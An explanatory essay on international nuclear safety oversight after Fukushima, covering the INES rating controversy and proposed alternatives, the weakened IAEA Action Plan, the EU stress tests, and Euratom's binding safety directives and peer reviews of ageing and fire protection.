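Japan first rated the Fukushima Daiichi accident at Level 4, according to *Appendix*, a survey of past accidents by the British geophysicist Smythe (2011). On 18 March, a week after the tsunami, NISA provisionally rated units 1, 2 and 3 at Level 5 each. It also gave Level 3 to the loss of cooling in Unit 4's spent fuel pool and to three reactors at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, according to Dalton's *Fukushima Daiichi events provisionally rated INES Level 5* (2011). On 12 April it replaced the three Level 5 ratings with a single Level 7, according to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES rating increased to Level 7*. Some foreign officials had rated the accident higher than Japan did at first. André-Claude Lacoste, the French regulator who had led the 2007 review mission to Tokyo, put it at Level 6 on 15 March.

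NISA had little information at first because the tsunami had cut power to the plant's instruments. The 2009 manual also encouraged a low initial rating, since it expects officials to base the provisional rating on what has occurred so far, even if a large release is possible. According to the IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), guidance written partly in response to Fukushima, the loss of cooling justified Level 3 from the first day, but nobody knew how much fuel had melted or how much radioactive material had escaped, so the true level could have been anything from 3 to 7. The IAEA now suggests announcing "at least Level 3", and "at least Level 5" once it is clear that a core has melted. Japan gave single numbers, which people could easily mistake for best estimates when they were closer to minimums.

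For 25 days, the official rating put Fukushima on a par with Three Mile Island. KUNC's *Fukushima vs Chernobyl still not equal* (2011) explained to American listeners that the later, higher rating came from new data on releases in the first days of the crisis. Many people could reasonably have thought that the plant had suddenly got worse, especially as the government had announced new evacuation areas beyond the 20-kilometre zone the day before the rating changed.

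The new number also caused confusion. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* mentioned the 10% comparison, but its headline implied that the two accidents were equally severe. Both reports also presented the 370,000 TBq as the amount of radioactive material released, when it was a weighted total. NISA's unweighted figures add up to about 136,000 TBq of iodine and caesium. These reports don't show what the public believed, but they do show that reporters who were trying to be accurate had trouble with the scale.

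METI promised an official rating of the Fukushima Daiichi accident once an expert committee had evaluated it. The Japanese Ministry of the Environment's page *International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)* still describes the accident as "provisionally evaluated as Level 7".

### What critics object to

The scale's most obvious weakness is that it stops at Level 7. Its designers wanted to separate Chernobyl clearly from lesser accidents, and it did so until Fukushima was also rated Level 7. If the tenfold steps continued, Level 8 would begin at about 500,000 TBq and Level 9 at about 5 million. Chernobyl would just reach Level 9, and Fukushima would be at Level 7 on NISA's estimate or Level 8 on the Commission's.

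Because INES levels are whole numbers, two severity estimates less than a factor of two apart can get different levels, while accidents that differ almost tenfold can share the same one.

Self-rating is a more serious problem, because a government can avoid an embarrassing rating by denying the event. The ruthenium cloud of 2017 has no rating. IRSN, the French institute that traced it towards the Urals, estimated a release of 100 to 300 TBq. INES multiplies ruthenium-106 releases by 6 to convert them to their iodine-131 equivalent, which gives 600 to 1,800 TBq, or Level 5. Russia denies that the release came from its territory, and the IAEA "strongly" recommends that other countries not offer opinions on a rating. The IAEA also acknowledges pressure within countries. Operators have a reason to argue for lower ratings where officials use them to measure performance.

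Many events have no INES rating. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and found INES scores for only 72. They also complained that the IAEA publishes no historical database of ratings. But they counted any event that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage, and INES leaves out accidents that involve no radiation risk, such as a fatal fall at a power station, so some of the unrated events were never meant to have a rating. Wheatley and his colleagues also calculated that Fukushima would need a level between 10 and 11 for the scale to match the financial damage. That figure fairly reflects how costly the accident was, but the cost also depends on evacuation decisions and on the value of land and property, which INES does not try to measure.

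### A continuous scale

Smythe proposed a replacement in 2011, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS). It has decimals and no upper limit, like an earthquake scale. The magnitude M depends only on R, the release to the air in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent:

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

Chernobyl scores 8.0. Fukushima scores 6.9 on NISA's first estimate, 7.1 on the Commission's and 7.3 on TEPCO's. The public could have seen from these values in April 2011 that Fukushima was a very large accident but roughly a tenth the size of Chernobyl, and later revisions would have changed the values only slightly. But the scale would not have helped in the first days, when nobody knew the size of the release.

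Smythe's own results depend heavily on the data he used. He gave Three Mile Island 7.9, above Fukushima, because he assumed a release ten times the official figure and did not convert it to its iodine equivalent. Nearly all of that release was noble gas, which has a weight of zero in the manual, so applying the manual's weights would have put the accident below 3. He gave the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym, in the Soviet Union, 7.3, but the release listed in the IAEA manual is about 50 times smaller and gives 5.6. In *Nuclear accidents*, a summary on his website, Smythe argued that four catastrophic accidents stand far above all the others, but two of the four are Three Mile Island and Kyshtym.

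A scale based only on releases would also leave out near misses and contained meltdowns. At Three Mile Island, the public needed to know that a core had melted even though little had escaped. Seismologists avoid a similar problem by reporting an earthquake's magnitude and its effects separately. Regulators could similarly keep the INES level and publish the estimated release next to it as a percentage of Chernobyl's, as Japan did.

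### The IAEA's defence and the slow revision

The IAEA's main answer is that INES is a communication tool, not a scientific measurement. Its 2014 guidance includes a model reply to the question of why two Level 7 accidents can have such different consequences. According to that reply, the rating reflects the amount released, while the effects depend on the wind, the population and the success of protective measures. This explains why accidents with similar releases can have different health effects, but the releases at Fukushima and Chernobyl were not similar in size.

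At least early on, the case for leaving the rating to the country concerned is stronger than the case for an international one. That country has the plant data, and rival ratings from abroad could confuse people who need clear instructions. The case for a national rating weakens with time. Years after an accident, when other countries have published their own measurements, an international panel could assign a final rating without interfering with the emergency response. The IAEA's guidance, however, leaves the final rating to the country too.

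The IAEA also warns against using ratings to compare countries, because countries report minor events differently and serious events are too rare for a useful comparison. For example, Smythe found the Sellafield site in Britain, which includes Windscale, unusually prominent in lists of incidents, and thought this was partly due to careful record-keeping there and under-reporting elsewhere.

After Fukushima, the Action Plan of September 2011 called for a review of how countries use the scale. The 2014 guidance on communication advised officials to base a provisional rating on the likely final outcome and to add up the releases from all reactors on a site, as Japan had done. In April 2018, officials from 51 countries reviewed a draft of a new manual. According to the IAEA, the draft updated the technical data behind the criteria, brought the terms into line with the safety standards and added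 a chapter on public communication. The IAEA's announcement did not mention new levels or outside raters. No new edition seems to have followed. The IAEA's page on the scale lists the version adopted on 1 July 2008 as current, and the NRC's instructions to its staff still refer to that version.

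## The IAEA Action Plan and the EU stress tests after Fukushima

The review of INES was a minor item in the IAEA's Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. When governments adopted the plan in September 2011, operators in the European Union had already been stress-testing their plants for three months. Both programmes were voluntary, but European governments learned far more about one another's reactors from the tests than the IAEA's members did from the plan.

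### What Amano proposed

At a ministerial conference in Vienna on 20 June 2011, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano proposed stronger safety standards, regular reviews of every plant, more effective regulators, better emergency arrangements and a wider role for the Agency in analysing accidents. He wanted each country to assess its plants against earthquakes, tsunamis and floods within 12 to 18 months.

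IAEA teams would then examine the randomly chosen tenth of the plants, since Amano thought it unrealistic to review all 440 reactors in a few years. Knowing that any plant could be next, operators would have another reason to keep standards high. Governments would have to consent in advance to reviews of any of their plants, but would not have to amend a treaty. Every member state would receive the reports, and follow-up missions would check what the host country had done in response.

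The IAEA (2011) reported afterwards that the proposals had broad support and that many delegations wanted them at the core of the plan. However, delegations had not committed themselves to anything by praising the speech, and resistance grew once the Agency turned the proposals into a draft.

### How the plan lost its commitments

The third draft reached member states at the end of August. *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*, a Reuters report in Eco-Business, compares it with the second. The IAEA had by then dropped both the one-in-ten target and the random selection. In the second draft, countries would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews". In the third, the IAEA "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews voluntarily. The second draft also called for every country with nuclear power to host an OSART mission within three years, and the third added the word "voluntarily". According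 to *IAEA chief* (2011), a DPA report in Trend, most of the deadlines for safety improvements had also been removed.

Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among the countries stressing the role of national authorities, while France wanted stricter international action. Kimball's *'Too weak'* (2011) also listed Russia as a supporter of the voluntary version of the plan, although Russia had called for compulsory standards and reviews earlier that year. AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011) reported that diplomats mainly blamed American pressure and that some also pointed to China.

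The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, argued that countries should first finish their national assessments, act on the results and use existing programmes. His point about priorities was fair, because only a national regulator can order repairs. But it does not explain why governments also refused to commit to inviting reviews later.

According to the IAEA, its Board of Governors approved the Action Plan on 13 September 2011 and its General Conference endorsed it on 22 September. Switzerland called the plan "a considerable step backwards" from what many states had wanted in June. *Atomic Agency Agrees to 'Watered-down' Nuclear Safety Tests* (Lynch, 2011) reported that Germany's envoy expressed regret and that Canada feared the text would look timid. All three countries still accepted the plan. The Board works by consensus, so they had to choose between a weak plan and no plan.

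The plan has twelve areas.

| Area | Main request |
|---|---|
| Safety assessments | States to check plants promptly against extreme natural hazards and correct weaknesses |
| IAEA peer reviews | The IAEA to improve its missions; states to host them voluntarily and regularly |
| Emergency preparedness | States to review their arrangements promptly, and regularly after that |
| Regulatory bodies | States to review their regulators, including their independence and resources |
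| Operators | States to see that operators improve their management, safety culture and technical capacity |
| Safety standards | The IAEA to review and revise them; states to use them as widely as possible |
| Legal framework | Parties to find ways to make the conventions more effective; states to work towards a global liability regime |
| New nuclear countries | States planning a first plant to base their preparations on IAEA standards |
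| Capacity building | States to train and keep enough competent staff |
| Protection from radiation | States and the IAEA to share knowledge on monitoring and clean-up |
| Communication | The IAEA to supply analysis and forecasts in an emergency |
| Research | States and the IAEA to carry out research on the accident's lessons and share the results |

### What the IAEA had done by 2015

IAEA staff divided the Action Plan into 39 sub-actions, 170 activities and about 650 tasks (IAEA, 2012). By the end of the programme in 2015, the IAEA had held nine international experts' meetings and sent 15 expert missions to Japan, according to its summary of the plan.

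After the accident, the IAEA added a set of questions based on Fukushima to its IRRS and emergency preparedness missions, and OSART teams began to examine how plants prepare for severe accidents. The IAEA also asked governments for permission to publish the results of missions from the previous ten years, and put summaries on its website.

Counts of tasks and meetings give little information about the host countries and cannot show how many plants became safer. At its usual pace, the OSART service would have reached at most 24 of the 29 countries with reactors within three years, so it could not have met the request for a mission to each.

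The strongest result is that, according to the IAEA (2015), every party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety with nuclear plants had reported on how the plants would withstand extreme events, and most of the assessments had gone through an international peer review. Parties also reported new mobile generators and pumps, and better ways to cool and vent containment buildings. The IAEA relied on what governments told it and did not say how many plants had made each improvement.

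Much of the work reported under the plan would have happened without it. The UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013) cites, under safety assessments, the EU stress test, which European leaders had requested six months before the plan existed. The government itself marked each action in the report as complete or not. The IAEA released its own method for assessing plants in November 2011, after the deadline for European operators to finish their stress tests.

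The IAEA concluded that its Action Plan had brought concrete results and had already made nuclear facilities safer (Kraev, 2015, *Post-Fukushima Action Plan Has Delivered Concrete Results, Says IAEA*). Plants probably were safer by then, but the evidence that the plan was the reason is much weaker, because the national regulators who ordered the upgrades had begun before it.

### The extraordinary meeting of 2012

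The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held an extraordinary meeting in Vienna from 27 to 31 August 2012, ahead of their next regular review. Li Ganjie, the head of China's regulator, presided. PreventionWeb's *IAEA chief urges states' vigorous action in implementing nuclear safety action plan* (2012) gives the number of parties as 75 and the number of participants as about 700. The parties compared their responses to Fukushima under six headings: external events, design, severe accidents, national organisations, emergency response and international cooperation.

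The meeting's main decision was to set up a working group to report in 2014 on ways to strengthen the Convention, including amendments if necessary. According to the European Commission's *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), most countries in the group wanted the Convention to take account of the IAEA's standards, the independence of regulators, wider use of peer review and more openness. The group could not impose these changes on the other countries, and the argument over amending the Convention ended with the Vienna Declaration of 2015.

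### The IAEA's verdict on the accident

The IAEA published its full account, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, in 2015. About 180 experts from 42 countries and several international bodies worked on the Director General's report and its five technical volumes.

In the foreword, Amano wrote that a major cause was the widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were so safe that such an accident was "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this, and neither regulators nor the government challenged it. The report, like the IRRS team in 2007, found that it was not always clear which public body was responsible for what. Planners had also not prepared for several reactors failing together at one site or for an accident during a natural disaster.

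The most troubling finding is that, before the accident, TEPCO had made trial calculations that gave flood levels similar to those of March 2011. The calculations used a government body's 2002 estimate of where a large offshore earthquake could strike. TEPCO was still studying the question when the tsunami came, and had taken no extra precautions in the meantime. Reviewers who only checked whether the plant met its approved flood level would have missed the danger, because that level was too low.

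### How the stress tests worked

European heads of government requested the stress tests on 24 and 25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami. ENSREG, the group of EU national regulators, and the European Commission settled the method in May, using a draft by the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA). It covered three topics:

- earthquakes, floods and extreme weather
- loss of electrical power, loss of the water that carries heat away from the plant, or both together
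- management of a severe accident, including a melting core

Operators had to assess conditions beyond the design basis. For floods, they had to raise the assumed water level step by step until something essential failed, to find any cliff edges. For power and cooling, they had to assume the loss of supplies, whatever the cause and however unlikely, and calculate how long they had to restore them before the fuel was damaged. This second exercise does not depend on a tsunami estimate, so it could have exposed the weakness at Fukushima Daiichi even with the wrong flood level.

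All 14 EU countries with operating reactors took part in the stress tests, as did Lithuania, which was decommissioning its plant, and two neighbours, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Commission counted 165 reactors: 132 in operation in the EU, 13 that had closed there since the tests began, 15 in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland.

Operators reported to their national regulators by 31 October 2011. The regulators checked the work, added requirements of their own and reported to the Commission by 31 December. An international peer review followed from January to April 2012, with more than 70 reviewers from 24 countries. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012) describes the review. At least three reviewers read each national report, and the reviewers sent over 2,000 written questions in all, or about 120 per country. The Convention's 2026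 review meeting covered a much broader subject and drew roughly 65 questions per report. In February, three teams spent two weeks in Luxembourg questioning regulators from all 17 countries. In March, groups of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited one plant of their choice.

No reviewer took part in the review of their own country. The regulator under review could comment on the draft report but, unlike a party to the Convention, could not block a finding, because the visiting team decided what went into the final report.

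The reviewers visited only 54 of the EU's 145 reactors, according to EUbusiness, so they judged most plants from documents.

### What the tests found

National regulators concluded that no plant had to close for technical reasons. The Commission relayed this conclusion but noted that it had no power to make such a judgement itself. The peer reviewers also found no sign that any plant broke the terms of its licence. Yet the Commission reported that practically all plants needed safety improvements and listed hundreds. These findings are compatible because a plant can meet its design basis and still fail in conditions slightly beyond it.

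| Finding | Extent |
|---|---|
| Less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling water | 4 reactors, in two countries |
| No earthquake instruments on the site | 10 reactors |
| Fully independent extra safety systems in protected buildings | 4 countries, with a fifth considering them |
| Mobile equipment, such as diesel generators, already available | 7 countries, with most of the others to follow |

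The Commission also found that many measures governments had agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were still pending. These included ways to prevent hydrogen explosions and filters that limit the release when operators vent a containment building. Fukushima showed the consequences of delaying such measures.

The stress tests were less thorough on natural hazards than on power and cooling. For earthquakes, nearly half of the 17 countries cited general safety margins instead of calculating margins for their own plants. Few had raised the flood level step by step as the method required, and some argued that a larger flood was too unlikely to consider. The peer review board accepted this argument only where local geography made such a flood practically impossible, and asked the other countries to do the analysis. It attributed the gaps partly to the short timetable. It also recommended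 common guidance from WENRA, a reassessment of natural hazards at least every ten years, and urgent measures to protect containment buildings.

Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) called the peer review a structural breakthrough in a field that had always been national, but doubted its impartiality because not all the regulators were independent. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) added that not all operators had reassessed their sites with current methods, which the board had largely conceded. Austria, which opposes nuclear power, had a member on the board but abstained when the other countries endorsed the report, according to Modern Power Systems (2012).

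### What the upgrades cost, and how long they took

The Commission estimated that upgrades would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor and €10 billion to €25 billion for all 132 reactors operating in the EU. The lower ends do not match, because 132 reactors at €30 million each would cost only about €4 billion, and the Commission did not explain the difference. It based the figures on estimates by the French regulator and presented them as provisional.

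Each country published a national action plan at the end of 2012, with a timetable for its improvements. According to NS Energy, regulators were to review one another's plans at a workshop in April 2013. The Commission wanted the vast majority of the improvements in place by 2015.

In France, the stress tests found that an event beyond the design basis could disable the emergency diesel generators that the operator, EDF, had at every reactor, together with the grid. In January 2012 the French regulator, ASN, concluded that no reactor had to shut down at once, but that continued operation required plants able to withstand more extreme events. In June it legally required EDF to define a "hardened core" of equipment that would still work after such an event. EDF also had to add one more large diesel generator at every reactor by the end of 2018, in a building that could withstand stronger earthquakes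 and floods. Until then, smaller temporary generators were to keep the instruments and control room lights working. EDF also set up a rapid response force of about 300 people at four bases, who could bring pumps and generators to any plant within a day.

The response force was fully in place by the end of 2015, but the large diesels took longer. EDF had trouble with construction, and in 2019 ASN extended the deadline to the end of 2020. The last diesel entered service around the beginning of 2021, almost ten years after the tsunami. Even France, with a powerful regulator and a single operator running one of the best-funded programmes in Europe, missed the Commission's target of 2015, so that target was probably never realistic for heavy equipment. The delay also shows the limits of a binding order. ASN could have shut down reactors that missed the deadline, but those reactors supplied most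 of the country's electricity, and it preferred to give EDF more time.

### Belarus and the other neighbours

The European Council wanted neighbouring countries to carry out similar tests. Switzerland and Ukraine went through the full process on the EU's timetable. Ukraine added the findings to its modernisation programme, for which the Commission was considering a Euratom loan. Turkey submitted a report in May 2012, Armenia worked on one with EU funding, and Russia assessed its plants by its own method. ENSREG's *Nuclear safety stress tests* states that ENSREG can organise peer reviews outside the EU only by prior agreement with the country's regulator.

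Belarus, the most difficult case, agreed in June 2011 to use the European stress test method and later began building its first nuclear plant, with two Russian-designed reactors, at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. Lithuania considered the site unsafe and opposed the project throughout. Belarus submitted its national report in 2017, and a European team visited in March 2018. That July, ENSREG published a generally favourable review, which recommended, among other things, more work on earthquake hazards and severe accidents. Belarus published a national action plan in 2019.

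The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020. Three months later, in February 2021, European reviewers went to the plant to check what Belarus had done about the recommendations. Improvements are usually easier before a reactor starts up, when the equipment is not yet radioactive, but the European regulators could not make Belarus wait.

Voluntary participation still gave Lithuania and the rest of the EU access to an independent assessment of a plant that Belarus did not have to show them. Without the 2011 agreement, they would have had only the reports that Belarus files under the Convention. But Belarus controlled the timing, which in practice determined how much influence the review had.

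### Why the stress tests went deeper

The tests inside the EU were also legally voluntary, but a government with reactors could not easily refuse tests that its own head of government had just joined the others in requesting. The same leaders set the deadlines, and every country met them. The Action Plan, by contrast, had lost most of its deadlines, and no one at the IAEA could set new ones.

The EU stress tests used a common method, which let reviewers notice missing work. A country that had not calculated its flood margins stood out from those that had, and the peer review board could point to the part of the specification that the country had skipped. Under the IAEA Action Plan, by contrast, each country could use the IAEA's method, another one or its own.

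Regulators published all 17 national stress test reports in English, many operators published theirs, and the final report assessed each country separately. ENSREG also held a public meeting in Brussels in January 2012 and collected questions online. The press could therefore compare countries, though the comparisons were not always useful. Nielsen (2012) reported that a leaked version of the Commission's results showed hundreds of defects, mostly in France, but France had by far the most reactors in the EU.

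The peer review's recommendations were not binding. They led to new equipment because national regulators with legal powers had taken part in the review and then wrote its findings into their own orders. This would work less well where the regulator is weak or depends on the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Foreign peer reviewers could draw attention to such a regulator but could not regulate in its place.

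### What the tests left out

The EU handled security separately, through a group of national experts that finished its work in May 2012. The group discussed terrorism, cyber-attacks and deliberate aircraft crashes in general terms but did not assess individual plants, because governments regard security as a national matter and keep the details secret.

Neither group fully covered aircraft impact. The stress tests covered some of its effects, because they assessed whether a plant could survive a loss of power and cooling, whatever the cause. They did not examine whether an airliner would break through a containment building. At a seminar in September 2012, experts reported that new reactors must be able to withstand the impact of a large aircraft without a release outside the containment, while the rules for existing plants differed between countries. The Commission acknowledged that neither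 the safety nor the security work had answered all the questions.

The review also left out off-site emergency plans, although they were one of the public's main concerns. The Commission counted 111 EU reactors with more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres, and ordered a separate study of off-site plans. No country analysed fuel melting in a spent fuel pool, which was one of the main fears at Fukushima Daiichi.

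Ageing received little attention in the stress tests, although the accident had happened at an old plant. The tests showed how much a reactor could withstand if its equipment was in the condition the operator assumed, but did not check whether decades of heat and radiation had weakened its metal, cables or concrete. The Commission asked regulators to consider ageing in their later safety reviews, and in 2017 European regulators began a joint review of ageing under the 2014 nuclear safety directive.

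## Euratom's binding safety directives

The European review of reactor ageing that began in 2017 was compulsory for EU members with reactors because a directive required governments to examine one safety topic together at least every six years. The earlier stress tests had rested on a political agreement. Directives bind member states to a result and leave them to write the national laws that achieve it. The nuclear safety directives come from Euratom, which has the same members and institutions as the EU but its own treaty. For decades it was unclear whether Euratom had the power to legislate on reactor safety.

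### The dispute over Euratom's powers

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 requires the Community to set uniform standards that protect workers and the public from radiation. It has no chapter on the safety of power plants. On a narrow reading, Euratom could limit people's exposure to radiation but not regulate how a country builds or runs its reactors.

The argument reached court because of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. A regional organisation that joins must declare which of the Convention's subjects fall within its powers. In 1994 the European Commission drafted a declaration claiming most of them. In December 1998 the Council, where the member states' governments decide, reduced the claim to radiation protection and information for emergency planning. The Commission sued two months later.

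According to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' judgment in *Commission v Council* (2002), the Commission accepted that the treaty gave Euratom no power to regulate the opening and operation of plants. But it argued that the risk from operating them was a matter of public health, which the treaty did cover. The Council replied that the member states had kept control of the plants.

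The Court mostly agreed with the Commission. It reasoned that protecting the public from radiation requires controlling the sources, and refused to draw "an artificial distinction" between public health and the safety of those sources. It then examined each disputed article of the Convention.

| Subject (article of the Convention) | Powers the Council declared in 1998 | What the Court found in 2002 |
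|---|---|---|
| Safety law and licensing (7) | None | Euratom can require states to run an authorisation system, but cannot itself authorise a plant |
| Safety assessment (14) | None | The Commission can recommend common rules and check how states monitor radioactivity |
| Radiation protection (15) | Shared with member states | Not in dispute |
| Emergency plans (16) | Only information for the public and neighbouring states | Euratom can require states to draw up plans |
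| Siting (17) | None | Euratom has some power, because the Commission reviews plans for radioactive waste that could contaminate another state |
| Design, construction and operation (18 and 19) | None | The Commission can recommend common rules |

Euratom could take part in the Convention's 2002 review meeting only on the subjects the Council had declared (Euratom, 2004). In April 2004 the Commission decided to send the IAEA a new instrument.

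The Commission also took the ruling as permission to legislate on plant safety under the treaty's health chapter, a view set out in a text published by Times Higher Education. This was a generous reading, since the Court had identified only a power to make recommendations on design and operation, though it had not ruled out further powers. In 2003 the Commission proposed a safety directive, but several governments, including Germany's and Britain's, blocked it. Governments later came to want a law, which made the legal question less important.

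### What regulators agreed without a law

Regulators were already aligning their rules. The heads of western Europe's nuclear regulators had founded WENRA in 1999, partly to assess reactors in countries applying to join the EU. In 2006 it published "reference levels" for existing reactors, a list of specific requirements drawn largely from the IAEA's standards. Each regulator checked whether its country's rules contained every requirement and whether the plants met them in practice, and regulators from other countries reviewed the answers. The members committed to closing the gaps by 2010, and after Fukushima they revised the levels to cover natural hazards more fully.

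The reference levels are much more detailed than the Convention. One requires designers to consider "credible combinations of individual events, including internal and external hazards", such as an earthquake that starts a fire. A regulator can copy such a requirement into its own rules and inspect against it.

WENRA could move quickly because its members wrote or enforced the national rules and so needed no treaty. But a regulator could promise only what its own powers allowed. Changes that needed a new law or more staff also needed the agreement of the government, which had made no commitment.

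### The directives of 2009 and 2014

Governments adopted the first directive in June 2009. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009) cites the Euratom Treaty's articles on health standards as its legal basis. According to GAO, it drew partly on IAEA safety documents and the Convention. States had until mid-2011 to write it into national law.

The original 2009 directive contained little that was not already in the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The 2014 amendment went further. *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*, an announcement by Germany's environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium), describes the amendment as the first to include substantive technical rules.

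| Subject | 2009 directive | Added in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Functionally separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, with sufficient powers and resources | Its own budget, enough qualified staff, rules on conflicts of interest, and no instructions from such bodies |
| Safety objective | None | Avoid early releases and large ones |
| Review of each plant | Regular assessment by the operator, supervised by the regulator | A full safety review at least every ten years |
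| Peer review | Of the regulator and national framework, at least every ten years | Also of one technical topic, at least every six years |

The 2014 additions on the regulator matter because a regulator can be separate on paper but have little real independence. The IAEA's reviewers were satisfied in 2007 with the separation of Japan's NISA from the energy agency, and NISA might have met the 2009 wording. It would have had more trouble meeting the 2014 text, which covers who funds a regulator and who can instruct it.

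The safety objective in Article 8a, reproduced by EU Monitor, requires states to ensure that plants are designed, built and run to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid two kinds of release. The first is an early release that calls for emergency measures outside the site "with insufficient time to implement them". The second is a large release requiring "protective measures that could not be limited in area or time", such as evacuating a region indefinitely.

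The full duty applies only to plants that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older plants, the objective is "a reference for the timely implementation of reasonably practicable safety improvements". The roughly 100 reactors now operating in the EU are all older plants. Hungary's Paks II project, licensed in 2022, is one of the few to which the full duty applies.

The French regulator's decision on the country's 32 oldest reactors shows how the weaker duty can work. In 2021, when it set the conditions for running these reactors beyond 40 years, it compared them with the EPR, the newest French design. It required changes to reduce the chance of a molten core burning through the concrete floor, which France had already wanted to make. A regulator that judged the same work impracticable could also claim to have used the objective as a reference, because the directive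 does not define "reasonably practicable".

### The review of ageing

The directive requires each member state to carry out a national assessment of the chosen topic, invite the other member states to review it, act on relevant findings and publish the reports. The Commission attends as an observer.

Sixteen EU countries took part in the first review, on ageing, together with Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Regulators published their national reports at the end of 2017. Reviewers and members of the public sent more than 2,300 questions, and about 140 experts discussed the answers in Luxembourg in May 2018.

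The European Commission's *First topical peer review on managing the ageing of nuclear installations* (2018) reported that every nuclear power plant had a programme for managing ageing and that the reviewers had found no major deficiencies, but that there were wide differences between countries. The reviewers listed 19 areas in which each country should reach an "expected level of performance". Research reactors did worse because their ageing programmes were neither regulated nor carried out systematically.

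Four subjects needed joint work: the overall programmes, reactor pressure vessels, concrete containment buildings, and buried or enclosed pipes that inspectors cannot see. According to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*, countries committed to inspecting hidden pipes better and ensuring that cables would still work in extreme accident conditions. The stress tests had not checked for weaknesses of this kind.

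Countries published action plans in 2019 and were to update them in 2021 and 2023. ENSREG's *TPR I National Action Plans* carries the disclaimer that each plan is the property of the member state, so finding out whether Europe's plants have improved means going through the plans country by country.

### The review of fire protection

The second review examined fire protection because fire can disable several safety systems at once and the stress tests had not covered it. Eighteen EU countries, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took part in the review, which ended in May 2025. It covered reactors, fuel factories, waste stores and plants being dismantled. Each country reported on a selection of installations meant to represent the rest.

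ENSREG's *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025) found no critical deficiencies. It lists 39 areas of good performance and 56 for improvement (ENSREG's website now gives 38 and 54). It also names three problems for joint action:

- Lessons from fires are scattered among databases and often lack detail.
- Analysts have too little guidance on turning the general objectives in the standards into detailed requirements.
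- Plants contain new sources of ignition, such as lithium-ion batteries.

The countries had already identified 43 of the 56 weaknesses in their own reports, so the foreign reviewers added 13. In France, for example, both points for attention, on sprinklers in fuel facilities and on collecting used firefighting water, came from the French self-assessment, according to ASNR's *Protection of French nuclear installations against the risk of fire*. Peer review can also prompt countries to report weaknesses themselves, since a regulator that expects foreign colleagues to question its report has good reason to name the faults first. But the figures don't show how many of the 43 the countries would have found and fixed without a review.

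The review also had only 48 reviewers for 22 countries, compared with more than 70 for 17 countries in the stress tests. They visited some research reactors, but the report mentions no visits to power plants. The board in charge wrote that covering so wide a subject with so few experts had been particularly demanding.

According to the report, analysts generally assume a single fire, although an earthquake could start several in different parts of a plant. This weakness did not become a formal finding. More than 12% of the fires in an OECD database of events at nuclear power plants occurred in combination with other hazards. Most countries rely on earthquake-resistant equipment, which is reasonable for the safety systems themselves but leaves the single-fire assumption untested.

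Joint Project (2025), a group of non-governmental organisations, had an independent expert question the participating countries. Its report highlights countries that apply only conventional fire rules to nuclear installations. Those rules are meant to protect people and property, not the systems that cool a reactor. ENSREG's report links this practice mainly to countries whose installations carry lower radiological risks, so it is less alarming than it sounds.

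Action plans were due in 2025 and 2026. Britain published its plan in 2026 (ONR, *Regulator confirms UK nuclear fire safety standards are robust following European-wide review*, 2026). The third review is scheduled to run from 2027 to 2031, but ENSREG has not yet chosen its topic.

### What the Commission can enforce

If a state fails to carry out a directive, the Commission can send it a formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion", and finally take it to the Court of Justice, which can fine a state that ignores a judgment. Belgium missed the 15 August 2017 deadline for writing the 2014 amendment into its law. It received a formal notice that December and reported some measures in February 2018, according to Agence Europe's *Three countries called on to transpose nuclear safety directive* (2018). The Commission considered them incomplete and sent a reasoned opinion in June. In its *June infringements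 package* (2018), the European Commission also called on Poland and Spain to finish implementing EU nuclear safety rules.

By the time it reported to the joint eighth and ninth review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, Euratom had closed seven infringement procedures over missing national legislation to implement the amended Nuclear Safety Directive. The Commission could then move from checking that national laws were complete to checking that they met the directive's requirements. The procedures made governments finish their legislation, which the Convention has no means of doing, but there is no sign that any of them led to a change at a reactor.

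The European Court of Auditors (2020) concluded that the Commission had met its responsibilities under the Euratom Treaty, but wanted it to update its procedures for checking national laws, giving opinions on nuclear investments and verifying radioactivity monitoring. The auditors did not examine how member states applied the rules or any technical question of safety, so their favourable conclusion does not cover the safety of the plants themselves. In 2026 they were more critical of the Commission's support for nuclear safety outside the EU, which lacked an up-to-date strategy, according to World Nuclear News' *EC needs strategy in efforts to improve global nuclear safety, say auditors*.

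The directives are strongest on institutions and timetables, because a court can easily establish whether a regulator has its own budget or whether a plant has had its ten-yearly review. A court would struggle to decide whether a €100 million upgrade was reasonably practicable, and the Commission has no reactor safety inspectors who could challenge the national regulator's view. Binding timetables are still useful, since Japan let its peer review lapse after 2007 partly because nothing obliged it to invite the team back.

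Britain offers a partial test of whether the legal duty matters. It left Euratom in 2020 and is now only an observer at ENSREG, but it joined the fire review voluntarily, according to ONR's *Second Topical Peer Review on fire safety published* (2023). Britain has an established regulator and evidently did not need to be forced. But it had little to fear from the review, so its choice does not show what a government with a weak regulator or an unpopular plant would do. For those governments, and for later ones that might want to cut a regulator's budget, a duty that the Commission can enforce in court is a real safeguard.

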